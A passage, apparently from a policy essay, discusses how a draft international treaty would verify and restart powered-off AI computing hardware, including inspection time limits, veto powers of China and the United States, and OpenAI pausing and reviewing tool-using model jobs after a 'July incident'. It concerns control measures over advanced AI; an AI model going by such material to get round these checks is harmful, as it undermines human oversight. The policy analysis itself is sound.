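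A time limit could stop the verifier from delaying forever. If inspectors had two weeks of full access and found no tampering, a neutral party's signature could replace the verifier's. The two weeks would have to exclude any days when the host kept the inspectors out, because otherwise the host could block them until the time limit passed.

Article VII of the draft treaty has no separate restart procedure. Hardware apparently stays off until the technical body finds that it can verify how the hardware is used. But any member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions. On a plain reading, China and the United States could each block a finding that would let the other's machines restart, and each could also veto a decision to power off its own machines.

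Even a company that controls all its own machines can take weeks to restart them. After the July incident, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with a route to the internet, then reviewed each job. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed further changes. On 18 August, a significant number were still paused, and OpenAI was giving priority to safety research. Much of the delay came from rebuilding its security, which a false alarm wouldn't require. But after a real breach, rival states would have to repair the modules and agree that the repair was good enough, so a host would need other machines for urgent work.
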